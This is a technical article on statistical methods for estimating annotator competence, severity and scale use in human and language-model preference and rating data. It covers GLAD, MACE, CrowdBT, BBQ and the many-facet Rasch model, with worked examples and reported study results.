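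Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD on 1,000 simulated images, half of them easy and half hard. All annotators labeled the easy images correctly, but on the hard ones the good annotators were right 95% of the time and the bad ones 54%. GLAD mislabeled 4.5% of the images, compared with 8.4% for Dawid–Skene and 11.2% for majority vote. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad annotators as 25 to 1, but with that mix the majority would almost never be wrong. The results fit the opposite ratio, with about two good annotators out of 50.

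If so, that would explain why Dawid–Skene did worse. Across all images, a bad annotator is right 77% of the time and a good one 97.5%, which gives the good annotator about three times the weight. On the hard images alone, the good annotator should have about 18 times the weight. The easy images make everyone look competent, so the model gives the few experts too little weight on the hard ones.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* says that its scores already account for difficulty because it estimates them jointly with the correct labels. This claim seems too strong, because when a pair divides the annotators evenly, everyone who judged it gets about half credit. A person who receives many hard pairs will therefore still look less competent than one who receives easy pairs.

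GLAD also did better than majority vote with real annotators. Twenty crowdworkers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment, and Whitehill and colleagues compared the results with labels from two certified experts. GLAD matched the experts on 78.12% of the photographs and majority vote on 71.88%, a difference of ten photographs. Labeling every smile as social rather than as real enjoyment would have matched the experts on 64%.

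In GLAD, as an item becomes harder, the accuracy of an annotator with positive ability approaches 50% but never falls below it. The model can therefore represent a question that leaves people guessing, but not one that leads otherwise competent people to the same wrong answer. This limit matters for the question about the shortest day.

### Careless answers

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) is mainly about crowdworkers who click quickly to earn more. In its model, MACE, an annotator who is paying attention to an item always gives the correct label, while one who isn't picks a label from a personal distribution that doesn't depend on the item, such as "always the first option" or "any option at random". The model estimates how often each annotator pays attention and how they choose labels when they don't.

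If an annotator pays attention 80% of the time and otherwise chooses the first response, a vote for the second response must be correct, because the annotator chooses it only when paying attention. A vote for the first response is much weaker evidence.

MACE assumes that annotators who try will answer correctly. Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators can try hard and still be wrong, but they accepted this simplification to keep the number of parameters small. It is a serious simplification for preference data, because MACE has to treat a sincere but mistaken belief that Mercury has the shortest day as a lapse of attention.

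They tested the model on three language tasks for which experts had supplied the answers. The table shows how closely several measures of an annotator's quality correlated with the share of items the annotator got right. A value of 1 would be a perfect correlation.

| Measure | Textual entailment | Order of events | Word sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with others | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
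| Average Cohen's κ with others | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| MACE without priors | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| MACE with priors | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With priors, MACE identified good annotators better than agreement rates did on all three tasks, which is evidence against removing people for low agreement. Hovy and colleagues add that each removal raises agreement, so developers have no way to tell when to stop.

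The labels themselves improved less. MACE labeled 93% of the entailment items correctly, compared with 90% for majority vote. For the order of events, MACE got 94% right and majority vote 93%, and both got 99% right for word sense. When most annotators are good, majority vote makes few errors, so even much better estimates of competence can correct only a few labels.

MACE can also be used to filter items, because it estimates how certain each label is. When Hovy and colleagues dropped the least certain 10% of items, accuracy rose to 95% for entailment and 97% for the order of events. This filtering gave more accurate labels than requiring a larger majority, and lost fewer items.

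### Priors for annotators with few labels

In the table above, priors raised the correlation for word sense from 0.44 to 0.90. A prior is an assumption about what annotators are generally like, which the model combines with each annotator's record. It usually works like imaginary answers added to the real ones.

In the example with Ana and Ben, we could give everyone one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary wrong answer. The same algorithm then estimates Ana and Ben's competence at 79% instead of 100%, and the chance that Jupiter is correct at 93%. It still favors the minority's answer, but with more sensible certainty.

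*Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, part of the guide to the Bayesian statistics program Stan, suggests a prior for Dawid–Skene that favours annotators who do better than chance. With two possible labels, the prior is equivalent to having seen each annotator give five correct answers and one wrong one for each true label, which implies a competence of 83%. If an annotator then labels three items that share a true label, their estimated competence for that label is 89% if all three answers are right and 56% if all three are wrong.

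A developer can also estimate the prior from the data, which statisticians call partial pooling. If most annotators in the pool are right about 70% of the time, the model pulls its estimate of a new annotator's accuracy towards 70%, and the pull weakens as that annotator labels more items. Hovy and colleagues used a different prior, which assumes that each annotator is attentive either almost always or almost never.

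### Competence in pairwise comparisons

The models so far treat each pair as a separate question with its own correct answer. When the same responses appear in several pairs, some comparisons help predict others. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, A probably beats C.

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, combined annotator quality with the Bradley–Terry model. Their model, CrowdBT, gives each response a score s and each annotator a competence η:

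P(annotator prefers A to B) = η·σ(s_A − s_B) + (1 − η)·σ(s_B − s_A)

The annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model with probability η and otherwise reverses the preference. If A's score is two points higher than B's, an annotator with η = 1 chooses A 88% of the time, and one with η = 0.9 about 80% of the time. An annotator with η = 0.5 chooses each response half the time, whatever the scores. The developer searches for the scores and competences that make all the observed choices most probable.

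Sparse comparisons can make the scores unstable. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) describes a remedy from Chen and colleagues, who add a virtual item and pretend that a perfect annotator compared it twice with every real item, with one win and one loss. This links all the items and keeps the scores from becoming extreme.

Bugakova and colleagues also point out that CrowdBT gets no information from an annotator who chooses by position on the screen, because it assigns that person an η near 0.5 and so gives their votes almost no weight. Their model estimates how strongly each annotator responds to position and other irrelevant features, so it can still use the judgments that position did not decide.

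Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, use another formula, which multiplies the difference in quality by the annotator's precision γ:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = F(γ·(s_A − s_B))

F can be the function σ or a similar curve. The two formulas describe different kinds of weak annotator. With σ and a precision of 0.5, an annotator mostly errs on close comparisons, choosing the better response 62% of the time when it leads by one point and 88% when it leads by four. A CrowdBT annotator with η = 0.8 makes mistakes even when the difference is obvious, choosing the better response 64% of the time at one point and 79% at four.

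Xie and colleagues prove that when annotators differ in precision, a model that estimates those differences gives more precise scores than one that treats everyone alike. The proof supports their decision to weight novices' opinions instead of filtering them out. But it applies to large samples and assumes that people choose according to the formula and independently of each other.

### A recent Bayesian model

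Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, present a model called BBQ. It assumes that an annotator makes an informed choice with probability q and otherwise flips a coin:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = q·σ(s_A − s_B) + (1 − q)·½

Substituting η = (1 + q)/2 into the CrowdBT formula gives exactly this expression, so BBQ is CrowdBT restricted to annotators who are no worse than chance. Only the fitting method is new. Aczel and colleagues put priors on the scores and on q, and replace CrowdBT's gradient steps, which might not converge, with EM.

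In each round, BBQ calculates the probability that each choice was informed and uses it as the choice's weight. Suppose an annotator has q = 0.6, and the current scores give A an 80% chance of beating B. If the annotator chooses A, the weight is 0.48/(0.48 + 0.20), or 0.71. If the annotator chooses B, the weight is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.20), or 0.38. A choice that disagrees with the current scores therefore gets less weight, but it still counts.

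The researchers compared BBQ with a version of CrowdBT and with a Bayesian Bradley–Terry model that does not account for annotator quality. They drew thousands of random samples of annotators from each dataset and checked how often each method ranked the same item first as a reference ranking. The first dataset below contains comparisons of language models, and the others contain comparisons of image compression methods.

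| Dataset | Ignoring annotator quality | CrowdBT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE | 97.4% | 82.7% | 98.5% |
| ConHa | 57.3% | 66.6% | 77.1% |
| IHQ, all annotators | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |
| IHQ, screened annotators | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| IHQ, unscreened annotators | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |

On three other datasets, every method found the top item at least 98.6% of the time. The gains were largest where annotator quality varied most and nearly vanished where a test of eyesight and screen quality had already removed weak annotators.

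In the IHQ results, modeling annotators worked about as well as filtering them. BBQ scored 99.3% with all annotators, and the simpler model scored 98.9% with only the screened ones. However, the screening did not depend on agreement with other annotators, so this is not a test of consensus filtering.

These results warrant caution. BBQ hardly changed the rest of the ranking. On the unscreened IHQ data, its rank correlation with the reference was 0.843, compared with 0.837 and 0.838 for the other methods. For ConHa and the three easy datasets, the reference was the ranking from the full dataset, so the test measured whether results repeat, not whether they are correct. The comparison used a simplified version of CrowdBT from Google Research. Aczel and Theis disclose that they worked for Mabyduck, which sells this kind of ranking and paid for the IHQ study.

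### How much data the models need

Rater models need an ID for each annotator, which can be an anonymous code, and they need annotators to label overlapping sets of items. If one team labels the first thousand pairs and another labels the next thousand, you can't tell from the votes which team is better. A developer can make the teams comparable by giving both some of the same pairs or some gold items.

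Each annotator must also label enough items. Even if we could check every answer, an accuracy estimate for someone who is right 80% of the time would have a standard error of nine percentage points with 20 answers and 18 points with five. In a rater model the correct answers are uncertain too, so the error is larger.

Log-odds weights make this problem worse because they grow without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. If 1,000 people who are right 60% of the time labeled three items each, about 216 would get all three right. Using observed accuracy in the formula would give each of those 216 an infinite weight, so any one of them could outvote any number of experienced annotators who had each made a single known mistake.

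Berend and Kontorovich compare ways to deal with this. One is to use the observed accuracy minus one half as the weight. A perfect record then has a weight of 0.5, only five times that of a 60% record, so this rule is safe but makes poor use of real experts. The other is to add a prior. For an annotator with k correct answers out of m, and a prior worth α correct and β wrong answers, the best weight is:

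ln((α + k)/(β + m − k))

Adding one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each record gives three out of three a weight of 1.39 and 95 out of 100 a weight of 2.77, so the longer record now counts for more, as it should.

Berend and Kontorovich simulated groups of five annotators to find how many checked answers per person the log-odds formula without a prior needed to outperform the other rules. It needed about 13 when they chose the competences to make the difference between the rules as large as possible. When they drew the competences at random between 0 and 100%, it needed about 60 just to outperform the cautious rule, and the version with a prior was better throughout.

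Preference datasets can easily fall short of such numbers. In HelpSteer3-Preference, even five labels per pair would average only about 31 per annotator. Aczel and colleagues found that BBQ did no better than the model without annotator quality when there were few annotators or few comparisons per annotator. They suspect that CrowdBT did badly on the full IHQ data because the crowdworkers had each made fewer than 40 comparisons.

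A prior prevents extreme weights, but it can't replace data about an annotator. Suppose the prior is worth six correct answers and four wrong ones, and the annotator who is right 95% of the time disagrees with the four who are right 60% of the time. After three correct answers out of three, the expert's weight is 0.81. After 19 out of 20 it is 1.61, just below the four others' combined weight of 1.62. After 38 out of 40 it reaches 1.99, enough to outvote them. Until the expert's weight passes 1.62, the model gives the same answer as a majority vote whenever these four oppose the expert.

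## Estimating severity and use of the rating scale

Competence models describe annotators who choose between right and wrong labels. Many preference datasets start from scores instead, such as 1 to 7 for helpfulness, and an annotator can rank responses perfectly while scoring all of them too low. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and attitudes, often handle the same problem among essay examiners with the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989. The model estimates each annotator's severity together with the quality of each response.

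### The many-facet Rasch model

The model gives the odds that an annotator will choose a score k over the score just below it:

ln(P(k)/P(k − 1)) = response quality − criterion difficulty − annotator severity − threshold for k

Every term is on the same logarithmic scale, so one point multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7.

Response quality is the latent quantity the developer wants to know. Criterion difficulty accounts for some criteria earning high marks more easily than others. For example, annotators may give a 7 more readily for clear writing than for complete coverage. Severity lowers the odds of every higher score by the same factor for all responses. The threshold for k is the quality at which scores of k and k − 1 are equally likely when severity and difficulty are both zero.

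For example, an annotator with zero severity might use a seven-point scale with thresholds of −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5 to judge a response of quality 4 on a criterion of zero difficulty. The log-odds of a 6 over a 5 are 4 − 3 = 1, so a 6 is 2.7 times as likely as a 5. The log-odds of a 7 over a 6 are 4 − 5 = −1, so a 7 is 0.37 times as likely as a 6. Repeating this calculation for every threshold gives a 57% chance of a 6, 21% each for a 5 and a 7, and 1% for a 4. For an annotator with a severity of 2, the most likely score drops to 5.

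To fit the model, a program searches for the quality and severity values that make the observed scores most probable. Adding one point to every quality and every severity changes none of the predictions, so the program has to fix a zero, often by setting the average severity to zero. A severity of 1 then means one point more severe than the average annotator in the pool. If the whole pool is too harsh, the estimates won't show it.

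Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, point out that the standard model also treats all annotators as equally consistent and each annotator's severity as constant. It therefore does not estimate competence. Generalized versions add a consistency term for each annotator, which multiplies differences in quality much like the precision term in some models of pairwise comparisons.

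### Annotators who avoid the ends of the scale

Some annotators rarely give very high or very low scores, a habit psychometricians call centrality. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025) gives the example of someone who uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. The paper detects centrality with a version of the model that estimates separate thresholds for each annotator.

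Suppose an annotator's thresholds are −8, −6, −1, 1, 6 and 8. The middle two are the same as before, but a response now needs a quality of 6, rather than 3, for a score of 6 to be as likely as a 5. The table compares this annotator with the two from the previous example.

| Annotator | Average score for a good response (quality 4) | Average score for a poor response (quality −4) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 6.0 | 2.0 |
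| Severe (severity 2) | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Avoids the ends | 5.1 | 2.9 |

A severe annotator and one who avoids the ends of the rating scale look almost the same when they rate only good responses, because both mark them down. Their ratings differ on poor responses, which the severe annotator also marks down and the other marks up.

The standard deviation of an annotator's thresholds summarizes their centrality, the habit of avoiding the ends of the scale. It is 3.4 for the typical annotator here and 5.8 for the one who avoids the ends. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's formula and index both imply that centrality goes with widely spaced thresholds, although one sentence in their paper links it to closely spaced ones. Eckes and Jin (2021) found that this standard deviation correlated with direct estimates of centrality much as theory predicts. Jin and Eckes (2022) advise against a common alternative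 called infit, which measures how far someone's scores depart from the model's predictions, because it can lead to wrong conclusions about centrality.

Thresholds need a lot of data, though. If an annotator has given only two 7s, the highest threshold depends on those two scores.

### When a 4 beats a 5

Fay is a lenient annotator (severity −2), and Gus is a severe one (severity 1). Fay gives response A a 5, and Gus gives response B a 4. If a developer turns these scores into a preference pair, A becomes the chosen response.

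With the original thresholds, an annotator of zero severity gives an average score of 5 to a response of quality 2 and 4 to a response of quality 0. Fay scores every response as if it were two points better than it is, so the corrected estimate for A is 2 − 2 = 0. Gus scores every response as if it were one point worse than it is, so the corrected estimate for B is 0 + 1 = 1, which makes B the better response.

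This reversal is far from certain. A single score measures a response's quality with a standard error of about 1.4 points, so B's one-point lead has a standard error of 2. Even if we knew both severities exactly, B would have only about a 69% chance of being better. If the annotators gave the same scores on four criteria and judged each criterion separately, the chance would rise to 84%. They may not judge them separately, because an overall impression of a response often influences all of its scores, which psychometricians call a halo effect.

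### Where severity cancels

If Gus had judged both responses, the correction would not have mattered. The difference between Gus's two impressions is:

(quality of A − difficulty − severity) − (quality of B − difficulty − severity) = quality of A − quality of B

Severity and difficulty both drop out, which is a good reason to ask annotators for direct comparisons.

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) demonstrates the same point with data from PRISM, a project in which people from many countries scored model responses from 0 to 100. Raj trained one reward model for everyone, then estimated an offset and a slope for each of 1,394 people to convert the model's score into the score that person would give. The offset represents how severe or lenient a person is, and the slope represents how much of the scale they use. Partial pooling pulls both estimates towards the population average.

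This reduced the typical error in predicting a person's scores from 25.5 to 23.3 points, compared with a single conversion for everyone. Correcting only the offset gave most of the improvement. But the reward model ranked 68.34% of pairs correctly both before and after the correction. Raj proves that this accuracy could not change, because any conversion that rises with quality leaves the order of two responses unchanged.

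So severity alone is no reason to fit a Rasch model to comparisons. Comparisons may also have advantages that correcting for severity can't provide. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to judge model-written legal documents generated at three intended levels of quality. For each task, a lawyer either compared the documents in pairs or scored all three against a list of criteria. The comparisons favoured the document of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the scores. Severity can't explain the gap, because each lawyer who scored a task scored all three of its documents.

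One likely reason is that the criteria were too coarse. On about three-quarters of the individual criteria, documents of different quality received the same points. However, the better documents were usually longer, so the lawyers may have been rewarding either thoroughness or length itself. Yang and colleagues estimate that length accounts for about two-thirds of the comparisons' advantage over chance.

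### Where severity still matters

Developers often build preference pairs from scores that different people gave, as in the example of Fay and Gus. Averaging several scores for each response helps, but if three lenient people happen to judge A and three severe ones judge B, A still gets the higher average.

Severity also matters for harm labels, because a developer usually needs to know whether a response is acceptable, not just whether it is better than another. The term can be confusing here because, if higher scores mean more harm, an annotator with high severity gives lower scores and so is less likely to call something harmful. Suppose a response has a harmfulness of 0.5 and the form offers only "harmful" and "not harmful", with a threshold of zero. An annotator with a severity of −1 will flag it 82% of the time, and one with a severity of 1.5 only 27% of the time. Even if both would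 rank all responses in the same order of harmfulness, the label depends on which of them rates the response.

Raj also tested the correction on a dataset of harm ratings. Adjusting both the offset and the slope reduced the prediction error by 9.7%, but adjusting either one alone made the predictions worse.

Even when one annotator scores both responses, severity can turn a preference into a tie. Suppose two responses have qualities of 4 and 6. A typical annotator gives them the same score about 31% of the time. An extremely lenient annotator, with a severity of −4, does so 95% of the time, and the shared score is almost always a 7. Correcting for severity can't recover the preference from two 7s, so the developer would need a longer scale or a direct comparison.

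Annotators also differ in how they use the scale on comparison forms. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants could answer that two responses were "about the same", and the researchers tested models only on pairs where a participant had called one response "much better". An annotator who avoids the ends of the scale would contribute very few pairs to such a test, even if their preferences were sound.

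### Severe annotators and agreement filters

An agreement filter can remove an annotator who ranks the responses perfectly. In this example, the other annotators agree on a score for each of five responses.

| Response | Other annotators | Severe annotator | Erratic annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The severe annotator orders all ten possible pairs as the others do but always scores two points too low. The erratic annotator's scores are never off by more than one point, but they reverse two of the ten pairs. Cohen's κ, with disagreements weighted by their square, is 0.5 for the severe annotator and 0.8 for the erratic one. A developer who requires 0.6 would wrongly keep the erratic annotator and drop the severe one. Rules that drop outlying scores have the same weakness, since a severe annotator's score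 is often the furthest from the rest.

In *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, Eckes found that examiners marking a test of German as a foreign language differed strongly in severity but were fairly consistent in their overall ratings. Elsewhere, Eckes says severity is generally considered the most pervasive and harmful rater effect.

A developer can avoid this mistake by measuring correlation instead of agreement. Subtracting two points from every score doesn't change a correlation, so the severe annotator would have a correlation of 1 and the erratic one 0.8. But correlation only helps the developer decide whom to keep. The developer still needs to correct the severe annotator's scores before combining them with anyone else's.

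### Overlap between annotators

Like competence models, the Rasch model requires annotators to judge some of the same items. Suppose one team scores only model X's responses and another scores only model Y's. The Rasch model's predictions stay the same if the quality of every Y response and the severity of everyone on the Y team both rise by one point, so collecting more data with this design cannot show which team is harsher.

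Not every pair of annotators has to share responses. If Fay shares responses with Gus, and Gus shares others with Hana, the model can compare Fay with Hana through Gus, but the uncertainty grows with each link. With the thresholds above and one criterion, 20 shared responses give a standard error of about 0.45 points for the difference in severity between two people. Across a chain of four such links, the standard error is about 0.9, almost as large as Gus's severity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest collecting three to five ratings per response, and they stress that the sets of responses must also overlap.

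A simpler method, which doesn't use a model, is to subtract each annotator's average score from their individual scores and divide by the standard deviation of their scores. This standardization removes differences in severity and in how widely annotators spread their scores. It works well if every annotator receives a large random sample from the same pool of responses, even if no two annotators judge the same response.

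Standardizing each annotator's scores fails when annotators see responses of different quality. Suppose two equally severe people judge different models. One gives scores of 5, 6 and 7 to a strong model, and the other gives 2, 3 and 4 to a weak one. Standardization turns the 5 into −1.2 and the 4 into +1.2, so the weak model's best response now ranks above the strong model's worst. The method has removed a difference in quality as if it were a difference in severity. This can easily happen if a developer sends difficult prompts to specialists, because models tend to answer those prompts less well.

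Raj's method avoids this error by comparing each person's scores with a shared reward model's predictions for the same responses, rather than with that person's own average. Someone who judges only excellent responses will not look lenient, as long as the reward model recognizes that the responses are excellent. With five or more ratings per person, the method outperformed a single conversion for everyone, whereas separate estimates for each person, with no pull towards the average, needed about 20 to match it. At around three ratings, the method did slightly worse than no personal correction. Raj reports that the pull towards the average made predictions worse for 28% of people, and warns that it may affect underrepresented groups most if they have given few ratings.

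### A corrected ranking of summarizers

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the Rasch model to a dataset that OpenAI researchers collected to study training on human feedback. Fifteen trained annotators scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 summarizers: 17 versions of language models, human writers, and a rule that copied an article's first three sentences.

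Three of the annotators were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe annotators, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale. On summaries scored by two people, weighted κ ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute these low values partly to the large number of 7s.

T5 had the highest average raw score among the language models, followed by a model trained on reference summaries of news articles and a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback. Correcting for annotators' severity and centrality moved that third model and a smaller one, also trained on human feedback, ahead of every other model and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw ranking misrepresented the models, and note that the annotators who judged the larger of these two had scored severely.

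If this result is right, a developer using uncorrected scores could have rejected the best training method. But there are several reasons to doubt the result.

The researchers fitted the model separately for each summarizer, so each fit had its own zero. Suppose one summarizer's two annotators have severities of 0 and 1, and another's have severities of 1 and 2. If each fit sets the average severity to zero, both pairs receive estimates of −0.5 and 0.5. The second summarizer then keeps its entire one-point disadvantage, which the correction should remove. Setting the zero another way would create other problems. The paper does not describe a step that places the 19 sets of estimates on a common scale.

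Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, faced the same problem when they fitted one scale to human ratings and another to model ratings. They warn against comparing values from the two scales directly, and they shifted one scale so that both gave a shared criterion the same difficulty. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried the natural solution, a single model with a term for each summarizer, but the data could not determine the model's values.

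In the original study, most annotators scored all 19 summaries of each article they received. A severe annotator would therefore lower all 19 averages by similar amounts, so correcting for severity should barely change the ranking. The large change may instead come from the separate scales, or from chance, since many summaries had scores from only one person.

Part of the change in ranking occurred without a correction for annotators. When Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a simpler statistical model with no annotator terms, the larger feedback model already rose from third to second among the language models.

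Nobody has a gold ranking of the 19 summarizers, so we can't tell whether the corrected order is closer to the truth. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reasonably call their results a proof of concept. The study provides good evidence that annotators differ in severity and centrality, but little evidence that correcting for these differences identified the best summarizer.

### Nine language models rate hate speech

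Language models used as annotators also differ in severity. Sachdeva and Boudol asked nine models to rate social media comments with a questionnaire that more than 11,000 people had already used. Its ten questions cover a range from mild disrespect to calls for genocide. The researchers put people and models on one scale by fixing the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each question at values estimated from the human ratings. They then estimated only the severity of each model and the thresholds, which all the models shared.

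All nine models were less severe than the median person, meaning they rated content as hateful more readily. Across a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe, and so closer to people.

A single severity value did not describe the models fully. They were especially likely to apply the general label "hate speech" but less likely to rate a comment as dehumanizing people or calling for violence or genocide. For one comment about violence against disabled people, 75% of people and 11% of the models rated it as calling for genocide. When the researchers reversed the order of the questions, severity rose significantly for the four least capable models. For one of them, GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by almost half. A severity estimate is therefore specific to the form as well as the annotator.

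Sachdeva and Boudol also checked whether the answer options worked as a scale. Nine of the ten questions had five options, and the four thresholds between them should rise in order. On the violence question, for example, the options ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". If the threshold for "agree" is lower than the threshold for "neither", then "neither" is not the most likely answer at any level of hatefulness. The thresholds for the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide followed no consistent order.

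The models nevertheless agreed well on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This can happen if all the models jump from one end of the scale to the other at about the same point, so that the five options work more like two. A developer who looked only at agreement would wrongly treat the steps between the options as meaningful.

The comparison is limited because the agreement figure comes from 70 comments and the thresholds from 5,990. The problem also occurs with people. The questionnaire's creators had reduced the genocide question from five options to two after finding that people did not use all five in order.

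Even after a correction for severity, people and models can disagree about which responses are good. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted the Rasch model separately to human scores and to scores from 17 small language models for the same 1,600 summaries. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37, or 0.69 when the analysis used only expert annotators and the larger models. The separate fits cause less trouble here than they would in a comparison of averages, because a correlation doesn't depend on where each scale has its zero.

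### An audit of model essay raters

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 language models as essay examiners, with hypotheses and methods set out before data collection. Each model scored 977 Brazilian student essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Because every model scored every essay, Sunkavalli could check the Rasch estimates against simple averages, and both put the models in the same order of severity.

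The most lenient model scored 30 points above the human reference on average, and the most severe scored 189 below it. Yet all 12 models had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. On a second set of essays, in English, the averages of two trained human examiners differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the models' averages spanned 15–33% of it.

The table shows four of the models on the Brazilian essays. The typical error is the root mean squared difference from the human score.

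| Model | Average difference from human score | Correlation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 |

Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation of all 12 models, but a filter that ranked them by typical error would place it near the bottom. Subtracting each model's average difference would reduce the error to about 158 points for Opus 4.6 and 163 for Nova 2 Lite, reversing their order by a small margin. One of Sunkavalli's planned tests found no clear evidence that correcting severity changes which models agree best with people by weighted κ, though it could have missed small or moderate changes.

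In a later test that was not part of the original plan, Sunkavalli used 100 essays to estimate each model's average difference from the human scores, then subtracted it from the model's scores for other essays. This correction reduced the typical error, averaged across the models, from 191 to 160 points, and a correction based on only ten essays reduced it to 167. Most of the error remained because the models also disagreed with the human scores about which essays were better.

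The benefit was greater for decisions with a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, one severe model failed 56% of all essays despite their passing human scores. Correction reduced this to 10% but raised the share of essays that wrongly passed from 1% to 16%. The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, so some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the human scores.

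Subtracting one number also works only if severity is the same for strong and weak essays. Relative to a human examiner, models were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones in two of the four English essay sets, and harsher on weak essays in another. A model that ranks essays correctly can therefore still need a different correction at each end of the scale.

Severity can also change over time, which psychometricians call drift. Human annotators may grow tired or compare each response with the one before it, and Mignemi and colleagues have extended the Rasch model to estimate both effects. A model annotator's severity can change abruptly with a new version. All five version changes that Sunkavalli examined shifted the average score, and moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered it by 133 points. If a developer scored old responses with 4.5 and new ones with 4.6, the new ones would look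 much worse even if quality had not changed.

Regular checks can catch most of these shifts. In Sunkavalli's simulations, scoring the same 20 essays with both versions detected each of the four larger changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest, a shift of 19 points, required about 100 essays.

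## When a correct minority can outweigh the majority

With log-odds weights, two accurate annotators can outvote three weaker ones. How much this improves a dataset depends on how often the two groups oppose each other, and on whether a developer can find the accurate annotators without gold items. Both questions have fairly clear answers if annotators err independently. The calculations below assume this, although real annotators' errors are often correlated.

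### Two experts and three novices

Suppose Ana and Ben, from the earlier example, are experts who are right about 95% of pairs, while Cara, Dev and Eli are novices who are right about 60%. Labels A and B are correct equally often. Each expert's vote has a weight of 2.94 and each novice's 0.41. When the experts agree, their combined weight of 5.89 exceeds the novices' 1.22. When the experts disagree, their votes cancel, and the label is the one most novices chose.

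| Experts | Novices | Share of pairs | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | At least one right | 84.5% | Right | Right |
| Both right | All wrong | 5.8% | Wrong | Right |
| One right | At least two right | 6.2% | Right | Right |
| One right | At most one right | 3.3% | Wrong | Wrong |
| Both wrong | All right | 0.05% | Right | Wrong |
| Both wrong | At least one wrong | 0.2% | Wrong | Wrong |

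Majority vote is right on 90.7% of pairs and the weighted vote on 96.4%, so weighting removes about three-fifths of the errors. Nearly all the gain comes from the 5.8% of pairs on which both experts are right and all three novices are wrong. When both experts disagree with all three novices, the experts are right 99% of the time.

At least one annotator is right on almost every pair that the majority gets wrong, and the weighted vote recovers 62% of these correct minority judgments. Most of the judgments it misses come from pairs where the experts disagree and the novices side with the wrong expert.

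Knowing who the experts are also lets the developer keep more data at almost the same accuracy. If the developer keeps only unanimous pairs, 19.5% of the data remains and 99.9% of its labels are right. Keeping every pair on which Ana and Ben agree leaves 90.5% of the data, with 99.7% of its labels right.

The gain shrinks quickly as the experts' advantage narrows. The novices are right 60% of the time in every row of this table:

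| Experts' competence | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 76.2% | 1.2 |
| 80% | 81.5% | 84.7% | 3.2 |
| 90% | 87.7% | 92.7% | 5.0 |
| 95% | 90.7% | 96.4% | 5.7 |

### Finding the experts from agreement

A developer who knows none of the correct labels can still measure how often any two annotators agree. Ana and Ben agree on 90.5% of pairs, an expert and a novice on 59%, and two novices on 52%. Two annotators who err independently can agree 90.5% of the time only if each is right at least that often or each is wrong at least that often.

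Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, turn these rates into estimates of competence. They rescale competence as θ = 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who never errs. Rescaling each agreement rate in the same way gives c = 2 × agreement − 1. If errors are independent, the value of c for two annotators is the product of their θs, so any three annotators i, j and k satisfy:

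θₖ² = (cᵢₖ × cⱼₖ) / cᵢⱼ

For Ana, with Ben and Cara as the other two, this gives 0.81 × 0.18/0.18 = 0.81, so her θ is 0.9 and her competence is 95%. For Cara, with Ana and Ben as the other two, it gives 0.18 × 0.18/0.81 = 0.04, so her θ is 0.2 and her competence is 60%. Unlike EM, the method doesn't need an initial guess at the labels or repeated rounds.

The formula needs at least three annotators who do better or worse than guessing. If there were only two and they agreed 68% of the time, each might be right 80% of the time, or one might always be right and the other right 68% of the time.

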